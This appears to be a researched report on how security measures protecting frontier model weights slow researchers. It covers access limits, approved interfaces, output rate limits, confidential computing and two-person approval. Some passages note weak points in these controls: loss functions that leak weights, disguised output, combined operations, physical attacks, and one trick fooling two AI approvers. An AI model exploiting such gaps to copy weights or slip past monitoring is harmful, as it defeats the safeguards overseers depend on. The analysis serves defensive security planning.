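# Researcher productivity losses from restricted access to frontier model weights

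## What model weights are, who works with them and how they are guarded

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and modify the model. To prevent theft, the companies that train the most capable AI models, often called frontier labs, limit who can read the weights, require a second person's consent for sensitive actions, monitor staff and isolate networks from one another. These measures can also slow the researchers who build and study the models. The productivity loss is the drop in useful research per unit of time when staff and computing power stay the same. Its size depends on how often a researcher's work involves the weights directly and how strictly the lab guards them.

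### The weights and what a thief gains

A large language model converts text into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic with its weights to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The weights are a very long list of numbers, which training adjusts until the predictions are good. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its own weights as "multi-terabyte" in its Risk Report of February 2026. Some developers let anyone download their weights. Others keep them closed, and restricted access is an issue for these closed models. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, defines a closed model as one that outsiders can reach only through controlled interfaces such as a chat product or an API (a channel for requests from other software).

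The best-known study of weight theft comes from RAND (2024), a US research organisation. RAND argues that the weights capture everything expensive about developing a model, including the computing power, the data and the improvements to the training method. It cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief avoids these costs and only has to pay to run the model, which cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens at the time. The thief also needs some knowledge of the architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

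A thief can also avoid the developer's safeguards. Some of these are classifiers, separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones. They run on the developer's servers and are not part of the weights. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on that document, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, because of its hacking ability, and surrounds Fable 5 with broader classifiers. Anyone who stole the weights of the public model would therefore have the restricted one. Other safeguards are in the weights, because the model has been trained to refuse some requests. A thief can remove these with further training, as Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group that works towards the highest level of protection, pointed out in *Security*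 (2025). Nobody can recall a stolen file, and RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

The defender's main advantage is the size of the files. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to cross a connection of one gigabit per second, and far longer if the lab throttles it. But RAND advises assuming an effective size at least ten times smaller than the actual one, because models still perform decently when each weight is rounded from two bytes to four bits, which shrinks the file to a quarter of its size, and because part of a model might be dangerous without the rest. Size does not protect algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make models better or cheaper to train. According to Thiergart, a couple of lines of code can contain one. RAND concluded in a later report that such secrets are harder to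 protect than weights because they are so widely distributed.

### One idea through the research cycle

Researchers who work on models repeatedly write code, run an experiment, read the result and revise. For example, a researcher might think the lab's newest model agrees with users too readily, and that extra training on examples of polite disagreement would fix it.

The researcher first collects the examples, writes a training script and tests it on a small model that isn't worth stealing. None of this uses the frontier model. To get a baseline, the researcher then asks the frontier model a few thousand questions and counts how often it gives way. This requires only the query access that a paying customer has.

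The training run then changes the weights. In a conventional set-up, the researcher's own script loads the weights and can do anything with them. This is direct access, which means permission to read the weights or to run arbitrary code on them. The two permissions are nearly equivalent, because code that returns one weight can be run repeatedly until it has returned them all. But this kind of extra training, called fine-tuning, does not strictly require direct access. RAND outlines an interface that would let researchers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. One of its two functions takes inputs and returns the results of the model's final layer. The other takes gradients, numbers that indicate how the output should change, and passes them back through the model.

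To check the result, the researcher asks the model the same questions again, then studies logs and charts. These require no further access to the model, but the researcher does have to get them out of the secured system. If the fix overcorrected and the model's answers now contradict every user, the researcher may want to find out why by inspecting activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer, or by changing some of them to see what happens. Researchers usually do this with direct access to the weights. RAND concedes that popular software for interpretability research and debugging exposes the full weights, and so is not compatible with any of the restricted interfaces RAND recommends. The researcher then revises the script and starts over.

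Any delay inside the loop recurs with every pass. If a pass takes T hours and a security measure adds d hours, the number of passes a researcher completes in a given time falls by a fraction d/(T + d). An hour's wait halves the output of someone whose experiments take an hour, but reduces the output of someone with week-long training runs by about 0.6 percent. This rough estimate overstates the loss where people can do something else while they wait, and it leaves out the experiments that the delay discourages them from trying.

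RAND judges that most uses of the weights do not require flexible read access, though the need varies by role. Model developers, who design and train the models, have direct access largely by custom, since much of their work could go through an interface like the one above. Infrastructure engineers, who keep the computing clusters running, have to load and move the weights and sometimes copy them, for instance when the company opens a new data centre. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, depend most on direct access. RAND uses interpretability as its example of research that would have to move onto a completely isolated network at the highest security level.

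Evaluators, who test what a model can do and how it behaves, can do much of their work through queries. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to run hacking evaluations in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, whose only outside connection is to the model's API. But evaluators often need unusual versions of a model. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on models that labs use internally, describes "helpful-only" versions without built-in safeguards, and versions with extra training on, for example, biological data, which show how dangerous a model could become in the wrong hands. Someone with more than query access has to make these versions, which are especially attractive targets for theft. AI agents also complicate access control, and Anthropic includes automated accounts as well as human ones in its effort to reduce standing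 access to the systems that contain weights.

### The five security levels

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff of frontier labs, to define five security levels (SLs) by the attackers each is likely to stop. SL1 protects against amateurs, roughly one person with some skill, several days and a budget of up to $1,000. SL2 protects against most professional hackers who attack opportunistically and with moderate effort. SL3 adds protection against criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 is meant to stop the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, the most capable of which can mount more than 100 such operations a year. SL5 is meant to stop the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

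Every level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table covers the ones that bear most on researchers.

| Level | Weight storage | Access | Approval | Monitoring | Network isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Encrypted, mainly in commercial cloud data centres | Relevant groups of employees | No specific rule | Log of which account accessed the weights and when | Ordinary firewall |
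| SL2 | Servers only, no laptops; stronger encryption | Relevant staff, including the full development team, with hardware security keys | No specific rule | Uneditable record of all sensitive actions; checks on copies | Work network separate from guest network |
| SL3 | A few central locations on dedicated machines; no private copies | Hardened interfaces only. Caps: 100 people for output-limited code, 50 for an isolated network, 20 for copying weights | Two people for changes to sensitive code; several, including an executive, for each full copy | Automated anomaly detection and manual spot checks | Cloud network for sensitive data only; isolated network as one option for flexible work |
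| SL4 | Physically separate set-ups; confidential computing | Specialised hardware that accepts only simple requests | Review period of, for example, 24 hours for changes to interface code | Hardware-protected logs; alert for any unfamiliar traffic | Few defined connections; hardware cap on total output, for example 5% of the weights' size a year |
| SL5 | Completely isolated network, or sealed modules that cannot output weights | Local, in person and never alone, except for production | Several people for any data leaving the isolated network | Constant supervision; frequent device inspections | No outside links except for production; at most 50 GB out a month |

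Confidential computing, in the SL4 row, keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the chip, which runs only code that the lab has checked in advance. The sealed modules at SL5 would hold the weights permanently and allow only fine-tuning and ordinary use. RAND knew of no existing module of this kind.

Researchers' access changes most between SL2 and SL3. At SL2 the whole development team may work on the weights and copy them to another server, provided the copy meets the same rules. At SL3 even authorised staff cannot read the weights directly in ordinary work. Instead, they use functions that the security team has vetted, run their own code under an output rate limit (a cap on how much data can leave the system), or work on an isolated network.

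RAND offers these security levels as a benchmark for calibration and explicitly not as a standard. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but agreed less as the levels rose. They disagreed about the top two levels because some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The most controversial measures were those expected to greatly harm productivity, collaboration and culture. SL5 was not achievable in 2024, and RAND thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

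### Where the leading labs stand

In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and getting to SL3, with perhaps a few advanced labs starting on SL4 and some far behind. Weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, which is not allowed at SL2 or above.

More recent evidence puts the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, slightly higher. Two people familiar with the matter said both are at or just below SL3. Their account appeared with the *Financial Times*' coverage of security reviews of the two companies, which Faisal (2026) summarised on 5 December 2026 in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Earlier that year, *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated frontier companies in general at broadly SL3, with a few measures closer to SL4.

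Two anonymous sources would be thin support on their own, but Anthropic's public statements fit their account. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report says that its protections do not cover state attackers or sophisticated insiders, and that no frontier developer currently meets that standard. Anthropic widened the exclusion of insiders in May 2025 by amending a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its safety commitments. The February 2026 report defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. This includes the researchers who work directly on the weights. RAND's third level, SL3, is supposed to stop insiders, so Anthropic aims lower than SL3 in this respect, which is consistent with a rating of "just below".

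Anthropic's published controls also mostly make direct access to the weights harder, and do much less to replace it. The company has described more than 100 controls, and the February report highlights ten. These include a second employee's approval for access to weights, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, a ban on unapproved software on staff devices, and limits on the rate at which data can leave sensitive environments. The software ban is an SL4 measure. The rate limits are close to one, but they work at the network level, while RAND calls for them in hardware. None of the ten is a hardened interface that would let researchers use the weights without being able to copy them, though Anthropic may have one, since the ten are only a selection. By the end of August 2026, Anthropic had also reduced the number of accounts with standing access and set its computing clusters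 to block all outbound traffic by default.

Some labs have named higher levels as goals. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends protection from about SL2 to about SL4 depending on a model's capabilities, with SL4 for the stage at which humans have largely dropped out of AI research. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the companies' safety plans, stresses that these are only recommendations. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the third version of Anthropic's policy names SL4 and recommends that the whole industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive. RAND expects SL4 to require significantly greater compromises on productivity, convenience and efficiency than any lower level.

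## Limiting who can read the weights, and the interfaces that replace direct access

The simplest way to make theft harder is to let fewer people read the weights. This also affects research directly, because most people with access have it for their work. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview with the RAND study's first author, reports that hundreds of employees had access even at the labs Nevo thought took security most seriously. Nevo considered that far too many, but called cutting the number "a very painful tradeoff", since model developers, infrastructure engineers and interpretability researchers did in some sense need access to do their jobs.

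The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how far to cut the number of people with access. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Nevo's figure dates from 2024, and Anthropic has since reduced the number of accounts with standing access.

### How the risk grows with the number of people

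Nevo uses a rough estimate to argue for giving few people read access. Suppose 50 employees have full read access, and the chief executive is 98% confident that each of them won't leak the weights. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36%. With five people, the chance is about 90%, and with 300 it is about 0.2%. Nevo doubts that any chief executive knows 50 people well enough to be 98% confident in each, given how valuable the weights are and that outsiders may bribe or extort staff.

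The estimate depends heavily on the independence assumption. Employees of one lab pass the same vetting and share a workplace culture, and a chief executive who misjudges one of them may misjudge others in the same way. If so, leaks would cluster, and the chance of at least one would be lower than the estimate implies. In the extreme case, where either all 50 employees would steal the weights or none would, the chance is 2%. The estimate also doesn't specify a time period, and the 98% is illustrative because nobody has measured the real rate.

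The public record suggests that the real rate of theft is much lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, found no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. The leaks that RAND counted involved models from Meta and Mistral, and the report evidently does not class them as thefts. If 300 people at even one lab had each had a 2% chance of stealing the weights, it would be very surprising to have no known thefts. If each had a 0.1% chance, the chance of no theft would be 74%. Some thefts may have gone unnoticed or undisclosed, but Nevo's 98% still looks too pessimistic as a forecast.

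Even at the lower rate, cutting the list from 300 people to 50 would reduce the chance of a leak from 26% to 5%. The effect on research depends on what the other 250 people can still do. Nevo proposes three substitutes for direct access: running pre-approved code, running unrestricted code with a limit on its output, and working in a secured room.

### Pre-approved code

With pre-approved code, researchers can use the weights only through functions that the security team has tested and found hard to abuse. Nevo suggests that a lab might want 50 or so of these for its own staff, in addition to ordinary queries. A researcher could still query the model, run standard evaluations, and fine-tune the model through the pair of functions described earlier, but couldn't do anything the designers hadn't foreseen.

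Loss functions are one example. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a score called the loss, and researchers often invent new ways to calculate it. RAND warns that an engineer can easily extract the weights through a function that accepts any loss the engineer supplies and returns its value. RAND's fine-tuning interface avoids this by returning the results of the model's final layer, from which the researcher can calculate a loss elsewhere, but this sends out a lot of data. If the final layer produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, fine-tuning on ten million tokens would send out 200 gigabytes. For a one-terabyte model, that is four times RAND's example of a yearly output cap at SL4. The loss calculation would therefore have to move inside the secured system, where the security team would have to approve it.

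Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that some of the employees interviewed for the RAND study had complained about having to use predefined code, but did not say how many. Such a requirement would make it hard to work in interactive notebooks, as researchers often do, running a few lines of code, looking at the result and deciding what to try next. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest security level, prohibits interactive coding in the "weight enclaves" that hold the most sensitive models. All code must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it can run there.

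If a notebook step takes a minute and approval takes an hour, the formula d/(T + d) gives a loss of 98%. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers would combine several ideas into one job or try them on less sensitive models first. Thiergart and colleagues allow code to run without full human review in confined environments outside the enclaves for this kind of rapid prototyping. But researchers could no longer explore the strongest model one quick step at a time.

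Pre-approved code also needs staff to keep adding functions as research changes, and reviewers who understand both security and machine learning. The code should depend on as little outside software as possible. RAND thinks that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review at SL4 because they have so many dependencies, and that securing them or building an in-house replacement would take a very significant effort.

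### Free code behind an output limit

The second substitute lets researchers run any code on the weights, so nobody has to predict what they will want to do. A researcher uploads code to a secure server, which runs it and returns the results through a rate-limited channel. The limit has to cover every kind of output, because the code could disguise the weights as something else. Nevo gave 100 bits per second as an example and argued that humans cannot meaningfully process more than that.

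| Output | Size | Time at 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | about 2,500 years |
| Recorded model activity | 1 gigabyte | about two and a half years |
| A plot, sent as an image | 100 kilobytes | over two hours |
| The data behind a simple plot | 3,200 bits | 32 seconds |

Good tools can reduce how much data has to be sent. A plot of 100 numbers at 32 bits each needs only 3,200 bits if the researcher's own computer draws it. To make this routine, the lab needs software that sends data instead of images and summarises logs before sending them. RAND adds that researchers need protection against accidentally using up their allowance.

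Text needs similar treatment. Someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 200 bits per second of uncompressed text, twice the limit. But *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of language models, points out that text is generally much easier to compress than weights, so a lab can set a stricter limit without depriving users of text. The paper also suggests that the most capable models could answer only short questions, with a strict limit on bits, while a weaker model writes the full replies.

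Thiergart and colleagues suggest other ways to save bandwidth, such as combining results inside the secured system or removing the model's written reasoning from its responses. These work when the researcher knows in advance which summary to ask for, but they are less useful to someone investigating why a model misbehaved, who may need the reasoning itself. Nevo's argument about human attention doesn't apply to AI agents that analyse results, since they can read much faster than people. These agents would have to run inside the secured system to avoid the bandwidth limit.

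The limit also has to apply to all users combined. If 100 researchers each had an allowance of 100 bits per second, a hacker who took over all their accounts could steal a tenth of a one-terabyte model in about two and a half years, and RAND assumes that the useful part of a model may be only that large.

RAND's examples show how hard it is to choose an export limit. In one, a server may send out 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. For a one-terabyte model, that is within RAND's suggested ceiling of 1% of the weights. In another, each researcher may export one gigabyte a month, with a maximum of, for example, 50 accounts. If every account used its full quota, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year, or 60% of the same model. The quota is much better for researchers, who could export a gigabyte of recorded activity at once instead of over 104 days, but it offers far less protection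 if many accounts are compromised.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about output limits. Some thought the limits were incredibly useful and could be implemented without significantly restricting legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work. RAND does not report measurements that would resolve the disagreement, and the answer probably depends on the research. Output limits hinder researchers little when the result is a score or a small chart, but a great deal when it is a large recording.

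### A secured room

The third substitute is a guarded room with computers that have no outside network connection, for research that requires both running custom code and examining large outputs. Researchers can run any code on the weights and look at as much output as they like, but they cannot take the data with them.

Working inside an isolated network preserves almost everything a researcher can do with the weights, but makes it harder to use the results anywhere else. Someone who wants to compare them with data on the ordinary network has to bring that data in. The lab needs guards, checks for hidden devices and enough computing power inside the isolated network to run the model. RAND considers this approach promising for the most flexible work, but more expensive and harder to scale than the other options. Its security also depends on people being able to carry out only a little information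 in their heads or on paper.

### How much research needs direct access

How much productivity researchers lose by using these substitutes depends on how often they need something the substitutes don't offer. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that almost all uses of AI, even by researchers at the labs, do not require direct access to the weights. He compares the weights to the most valuable private keys in cryptography, which billions of people rely on to use the internet securely but hardly anyone needs to handle. He concedes that, all else equal, giving fewer employees access makes it harder for some people to contribute. Governments and philanthropists could reduce this loss by funding open, well-documented software that shows labs how to let staff query and fine-tune models securely.

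Brundage is very likely right if one only counts uses. In the earlier example of a model that agrees too readily, the researcher sent thousands of queries for every training run. But a few steps can delay a whole project. Suppose a project has 100 one-hour steps, and only five need direct access. If restricted access adds eight hours to each of those five, the project takes 140 hours instead of 100, and the researcher completes 29% fewer projects in the same time.

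Thiergart and colleagues list training, fine-tuning, interpretability work and ordinary inference (running the model to get an answer) as operations that require direct access to the weights. This does not contradict Brundage, who is talking about access by people, because their list is about computer systems. For example, when a customer asks a chatbot a question, a program reads the weights without the customer ever seeing them.

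A lab can separate people from the weights in the same way during much of its training. A researcher who wants to try new data with an established method only needs to choose the settings and start the run. Separation is harder when the research is on the method itself. A change to the model's architecture, or a loss that depends on its middle layers, requires new code that works directly on the weights. Researchers can develop much of this code on small models, but some faults appear only at full scale, and researchers would have to find those through the restricted interface.

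Interpretability is the hardest case for Brundage's claim, mainly because of the amount of data. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, recording all of them takes two megabytes per token. One gigabyte then covers only 500 tokens, which is less than a page of text. Researchers often want to study far more text than that, so under an output limit they would have to do the analysis on the secure server and export only the conclusions.

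This works well enough for planned measurements. For example, a researcher could train a small program on the server to detect deception from the model's activations, then export its accuracy. It's much less suitable for open-ended exploration, where the researcher doesn't yet know what to look for. Such work would probably have to move to a secured room, though Nevo notes that people disagree about whether certain kinds of interpretability research need to read large parts of the weights freely. Brundage's claim seems right for most researchers, but may not hold for those who study the model's internals.

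### Confidential computing

None of these substitutes is secure if an attacker can read the weights from the server's memory. Confidential computing, an SL4 measure, is meant to prevent this by keeping the decryption key and the decrypted weights only inside a protected part of the chip. When the machine starts, the hardware issues a signed record of the software it has loaded, which the lab can check. The approved software then runs the model and outputs only the answer.

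This can shorten the list of people with access with little effect on their work, because the engineers who operate the machines no longer need to be able to read the weights on them. However, it does not give researchers more freedom. It accepts only approved code, so it enforces the first substitute more strongly, with the same loss of flexibility.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though it was not ready for production in 2024. Nevo expected it to slow models down very little once the infrastructure existed. Three later studies measured the slowdown on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for AI. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covered training on several GPUs at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on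 NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) covered two fairly small models running on a single GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) covered both inference and training on a newer chip.

| Study | Hardware | Task | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Four GPUs | Training GPT-2-XL, after tuning | 3.03 times slower |
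| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Inference | 15–17% less text per second; 21–27% longer waits |
| Asad and Grunseid | One to eight B200s | Inference, well-configured software | about 1–3% less text per second |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Inference, unmodified software | about 34–39% less text per second |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% longer; 24% with a lower-precision number format |

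(Wang and colleagues themselves report throughput losses of 18% and 21%, because they divide the difference by the slower speed.)

The studies used different models, chips and software, so the fall from threefold to about a tenth in training cannot be attributed to progress alone. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but they ran each test with and without protection on the same machine and report poor results as well as good ones.

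They attribute the slowdown to communication between the GPU and the rest of the computer, and between GPUs. Protection hardly affects the calculations. Each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, so software that sends many separate commands slows down most. In a simplified test with about 181 commands per step, protection made each step 2.4 times slower, but only 4% slower when the software bundled all the commands together.

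Researchers often run commands one at a time, rather than bundling them as companies can in a finished product, so that they can stop between operations to inspect or change the activations. When Asad and Grunseid ran a real model this way, protection cut its speed from 246 to 127 tokens per second. The 1–3% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the slowdown for interpretability research.

Other drawbacks affect researchers more than customers. The protected mode turns off detailed GPU profiling, which engineers use to find out why code is slow, because the profiler could leak protected data. In one test, copying data onto the GPU was about 15 times slower. That matters little to a company that loads a model once and runs it for weeks, but more to a researcher who keeps switching between versions. The mode also blocks direct transfers between GPUs in different machines. Asad and Grunseid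 did not measure this effect, so their training figures do not cover the largest runs, which use many machines.

With a fixed amount of computing power, a lab whose training runs take 13% longer can complete about 12% fewer of them in the same time. Buying more chips can make up for some of the lost speed, but it would not restore the profiling tools or speed up the approval of new code.

Confidential computing also leaves several ways to steal a model. It does not stop someone from training a copy on the model's answers, and the lab still has to trust the people who approve the code. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the makers of current commercial chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. The chips also do not prevent an attacker from combining several permitted operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone. Approving whole sequences of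 operations might prevent this, but it would give researchers even less freedom to combine the approved functions in new ways.

The sealed modules that RAND proposed for SL5 would go further, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still treats them as a technology to be developed. RAND left open how much researchers could change the architecture or loss function of a model inside one.

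## Approval by several people and monitored work environments

A lab can require a second person to approve sensitive actions, and it can run monitoring software that stops anything resembling theft. These measures protect against the people who keep direct access to the weights and against hackers who take over their accounts. Both slow research mainly by making people wait for somebody else.

### A request from submission to expiry

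Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one such approval procedure. The company activated it with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) in its own policy, a different scale from RAND's SL1 to SL5. An employee who needs access to weights authenticates with a physical security key, writes a justification and gets authorisation from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. A hacker who takes over a single account is therefore less likely to reach the weights.

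Suppose a researcher wants to inspect the activations of a newly fine-tuned model. The request takes five minutes to write, then waits in a queue until an approver is free and notices it. The approver spends ten minutes checking that the request comes from the researcher, that the reason makes sense and that the access is no wider than the task needs. If the justification is too vague, the approver refuses, and the researcher has to rewrite the request and queue again. The time limit on the permission starts at approval, so a two-hour permission expires before the job starts if the computing cluster is busy for three hours.

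If all this takes four hours, 15 minutes of it is work and the rest is waiting. Refusals and lapsed permissions add to the wait. If one request in five fails and has to go through the queue again, the average time rises from four hours to five. Requiring more approvers also lengthens the wait, because work can't start until the slowest one answers. If each of two approvers has an even chance of answering within an hour, both will do so only a quarter of the time.

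### The cost of a four-hour wait

Suppose a researcher's experiment cycle lasts five hours, from writing the code to reading the result. If half the runs wait four hours for approval, the average cycle lasts seven hours, and a 50-hour week holds about 7 runs instead of 10. The researcher makes between three and four requests in that week. The procedure takes just under an hour of the two employees' time, while the waiting takes more than 13 hours. Simplifying the form would therefore save very little time, but faster answers or fewer requests would recover most of the loss.

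| Arrangement | Average cycle | Runs in 50 hours | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 5 hours | 10 | none |
| Half the runs wait four hours | 7 hours | 7.1 | 29% |
| Half the runs wait one hour | 5.5 hours | 9.1 | 9% |
| A tenth of the runs wait four hours | 5.4 hours | 9.3 | 7% |
| One four-hour wait a week, then a standing permission | 5.4 hours | 9.2 | 8% |

The lab can answer requests within an hour only if it has approvers on duty who have little else to do. It can cut the share of runs that wait from a half to a tenth by sorting requests by risk. Rerunning an approved script on new data could go through automatically, while copying the weights would still need approval from several people. An attacker will try to make a theft look routine, so the lab has to sort requests using facts that the requester can't easily fake, such as whether the code has changed and how much data will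 leave the system.

Standing permissions recover about as much time but weaken the protection more. A week-long permission stays open for 168 hours. Separate five-hour permissions for the same researcher's requests would be open for about 18 hours in total that week, so a hacker who took over the account would have roughly nine times as long to use a standing permission. The lab can reduce this risk by tying the permission to one script, which the researcher can run as often as needed but cannot edit without asking again.

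Researchers can also start another experiment while they wait, but this helps only if they have attention to spare. If each run needs two and a half hours of the researcher's attention and the computer does the rest, one person can manage at most 20 runs a week. In that case, someone who keeps two experiments going completes 20 runs without approvals and about 14 with them, which is still a 29% loss. Keeping a third experiment going restores the total to 20. This estimate leaves out the effort of switching between projects, and a researcher whose next experiment depends on the last result has nothing to run in parallel.

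Labs can redirect computing power more easily than researchers' attention. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI confined Astra, then an unreleased model, to higher-security research environments because of its possible hacking ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models. The increase made up for about 85% of the drop, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. This was a restriction on where the model could run rather than an approval rule, but researchers waiting for approval could hand over their GPUs in the same way. Because an experiment on another model may not answer a question about Astra, the GPU figures understate the loss to research on the restricted model.

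### Evidence from code review

Four hours is an illustrative figure. Measurements of similar waits come from code review, in which a colleague has to accept a programmer's change before it is merged into the shared code. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) covers 569,914 reviews from Gerrit and Phabricator, two code review tools. It splits each review into phases and finds that unproductive time builds up before the first response and between acceptance and merging. Earlier studies had mostly measured the time to acceptance and so missed the delay after it.

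The same delay can occur after an access request is approved. The researcher may be busy with something else when the approval arrives, and a short-lived permission can expire before they return to it.

The data also suggest that smaller changes, and changes by authors with more successful past reviews, get a first response sooner. Narrow access requests may also move faster. But the study was observational, so it doesn't establish that splitting a large request into small ones would save time. Quick responses to familiar colleagues are also less desirable in security than in programming, because a spy would most want to take over the account of someone approvers trust.

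*Nudge* (2020) describes a system that sends reminders about overdue code reviews. It measures success in calendar time and assumes that total effort stays the same, because reminders only move the work earlier. A lab could test reminders in its own approval process by sending them for some requests and not others. The paper leaves open whether people who receive reminders rush and do worse work. This would be a serious drawback for access to weights, since an approver who agrees without reading the request provides almost no protection.

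The length of code review delays probably doesn't transfer to access requests. A code reviewer may have to read hundreds of lines, while an access request can be a single paragraph. On the other hand, fewer people may have the authority to approve access to the weights than are able to review a piece of code. The two places where time is lost are more likely to carry over, because both processes depend on busy people noticing that someone needs them.

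### What Anthropic has published

The clearest statement about the burden in Anthropic's report is that the company's measures for code changes work "without significantly reducing engineering velocity". For repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure, Anthropic began to require additional reviews of some changes, cryptographic signatures on all changes and a designated team for each critical part. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files, and to speed up the re-review of small updates to code that has already passed review.

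This is some evidence that a lab can add review without slowing its engineers much, although it comes from the company and includes no measurements. It does not cover requests for access to weights, and neither the report nor Anthropic's announcement of the same controls gives a typical waiting time for such requests. The report lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the remaining tasks. Some work evidently still went around the controls in May 2025, so the burden may have grown as Anthropic closed the gaps. The controls also need staff. At the time, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security and related roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% range expected under the ASL-3 standard.

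At the same time, Anthropic introduced limits on outbound bandwidth, which restrict how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights, whoever is sending it. The company called the limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until even an attacker who had deeply compromised its systems would find it very hard to extract the weights unnoticed. It described them as a step towards air-gapped networks, which it might eventually need to protect the weights. To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out which data was leaving its systems and why, which also helped it detect attacks. The report doesn't include the actual limits. They would hardly affect researchers if they were loose, but strict limits would cause the same difficulties as output rate limits on individual researchers.

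Anthropic's policy document has changed more since May 2025 than these controls have. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, now covers industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, rules for regular risk reports and governance in its main text, and an appendix has notes on the safety levels. The February 2026 Risk Report still listed two-person approval and the bandwidth limits, and Anthropic later tightened the rules by cutting standing access. Employees who lost standing access but still need the weights presumably have to request access each time, so approvals probably take Anthropic's researchers more time than they did in May 2025.

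### Agents that launch many short experiments

Approval delays matter much more when AI agents run the experiments. A one-hour wait for approval makes a ten-minute run take seventy minutes, so an agent that could complete six runs an hour completes fewer than one, a loss of 86%. The agent can work on something else while it waits, but if every run needs approval, the number of human approvers soon limits the number of experiments.

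In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. If those agents did nothing but run ten-minute experiments, they would launch about 149 per human workday, and approving them at five minutes each would take more than 12 hours. The real number would be lower because agents spend much of their time on other work, but approving even a tenth as many would take someone more than an hour a day for each researcher.

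Waits also grow faster than the workload. In the simplest model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and review times vary at random, the average time from submission to decision is s/(1 − u), where s is the average length of a review and u is the share of time the approver is busy. If reviews average five minutes, an approver who is busy half the time answers after ten minutes on average. At 90% the average is 50 minutes, and at 95% it is 100 minutes. If requests arrive faster than the approver can review them, the queue keeps growing. A lab that wants quick answers therefore has to pay for approvers who are often idle, or send them fewer requests.

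Batching experiments would reduce the number of approval requests. If one request covers 50 ten-minute runs, the hour's wait adds only 12% to the total running time. But approvers would be agreeing to code that the agent hasn't written yet, so the request would have to specify which model the agent may use, what it may change, how much data may leave and when the permission ends.

Agents on longer tasks often need a person anyway. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Approval could happen during one of these interruptions and add little delay. This benefit will shrink as agents improve and need fewer interventions, because approval would then become the main reason for them to stop.

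AI systems could also approve requests, much as Claude already helps Anthropic review routine code, and they would answer within minutes at any hour. But requiring a second person protects the weights because two people are unlikely to fail in the same way, while the same trick may work on two copies of one model. AI approval is therefore safer for low-risk requests than as a replacement for the second person in the most sensitive ones.

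### When monitoring stops legitimate work

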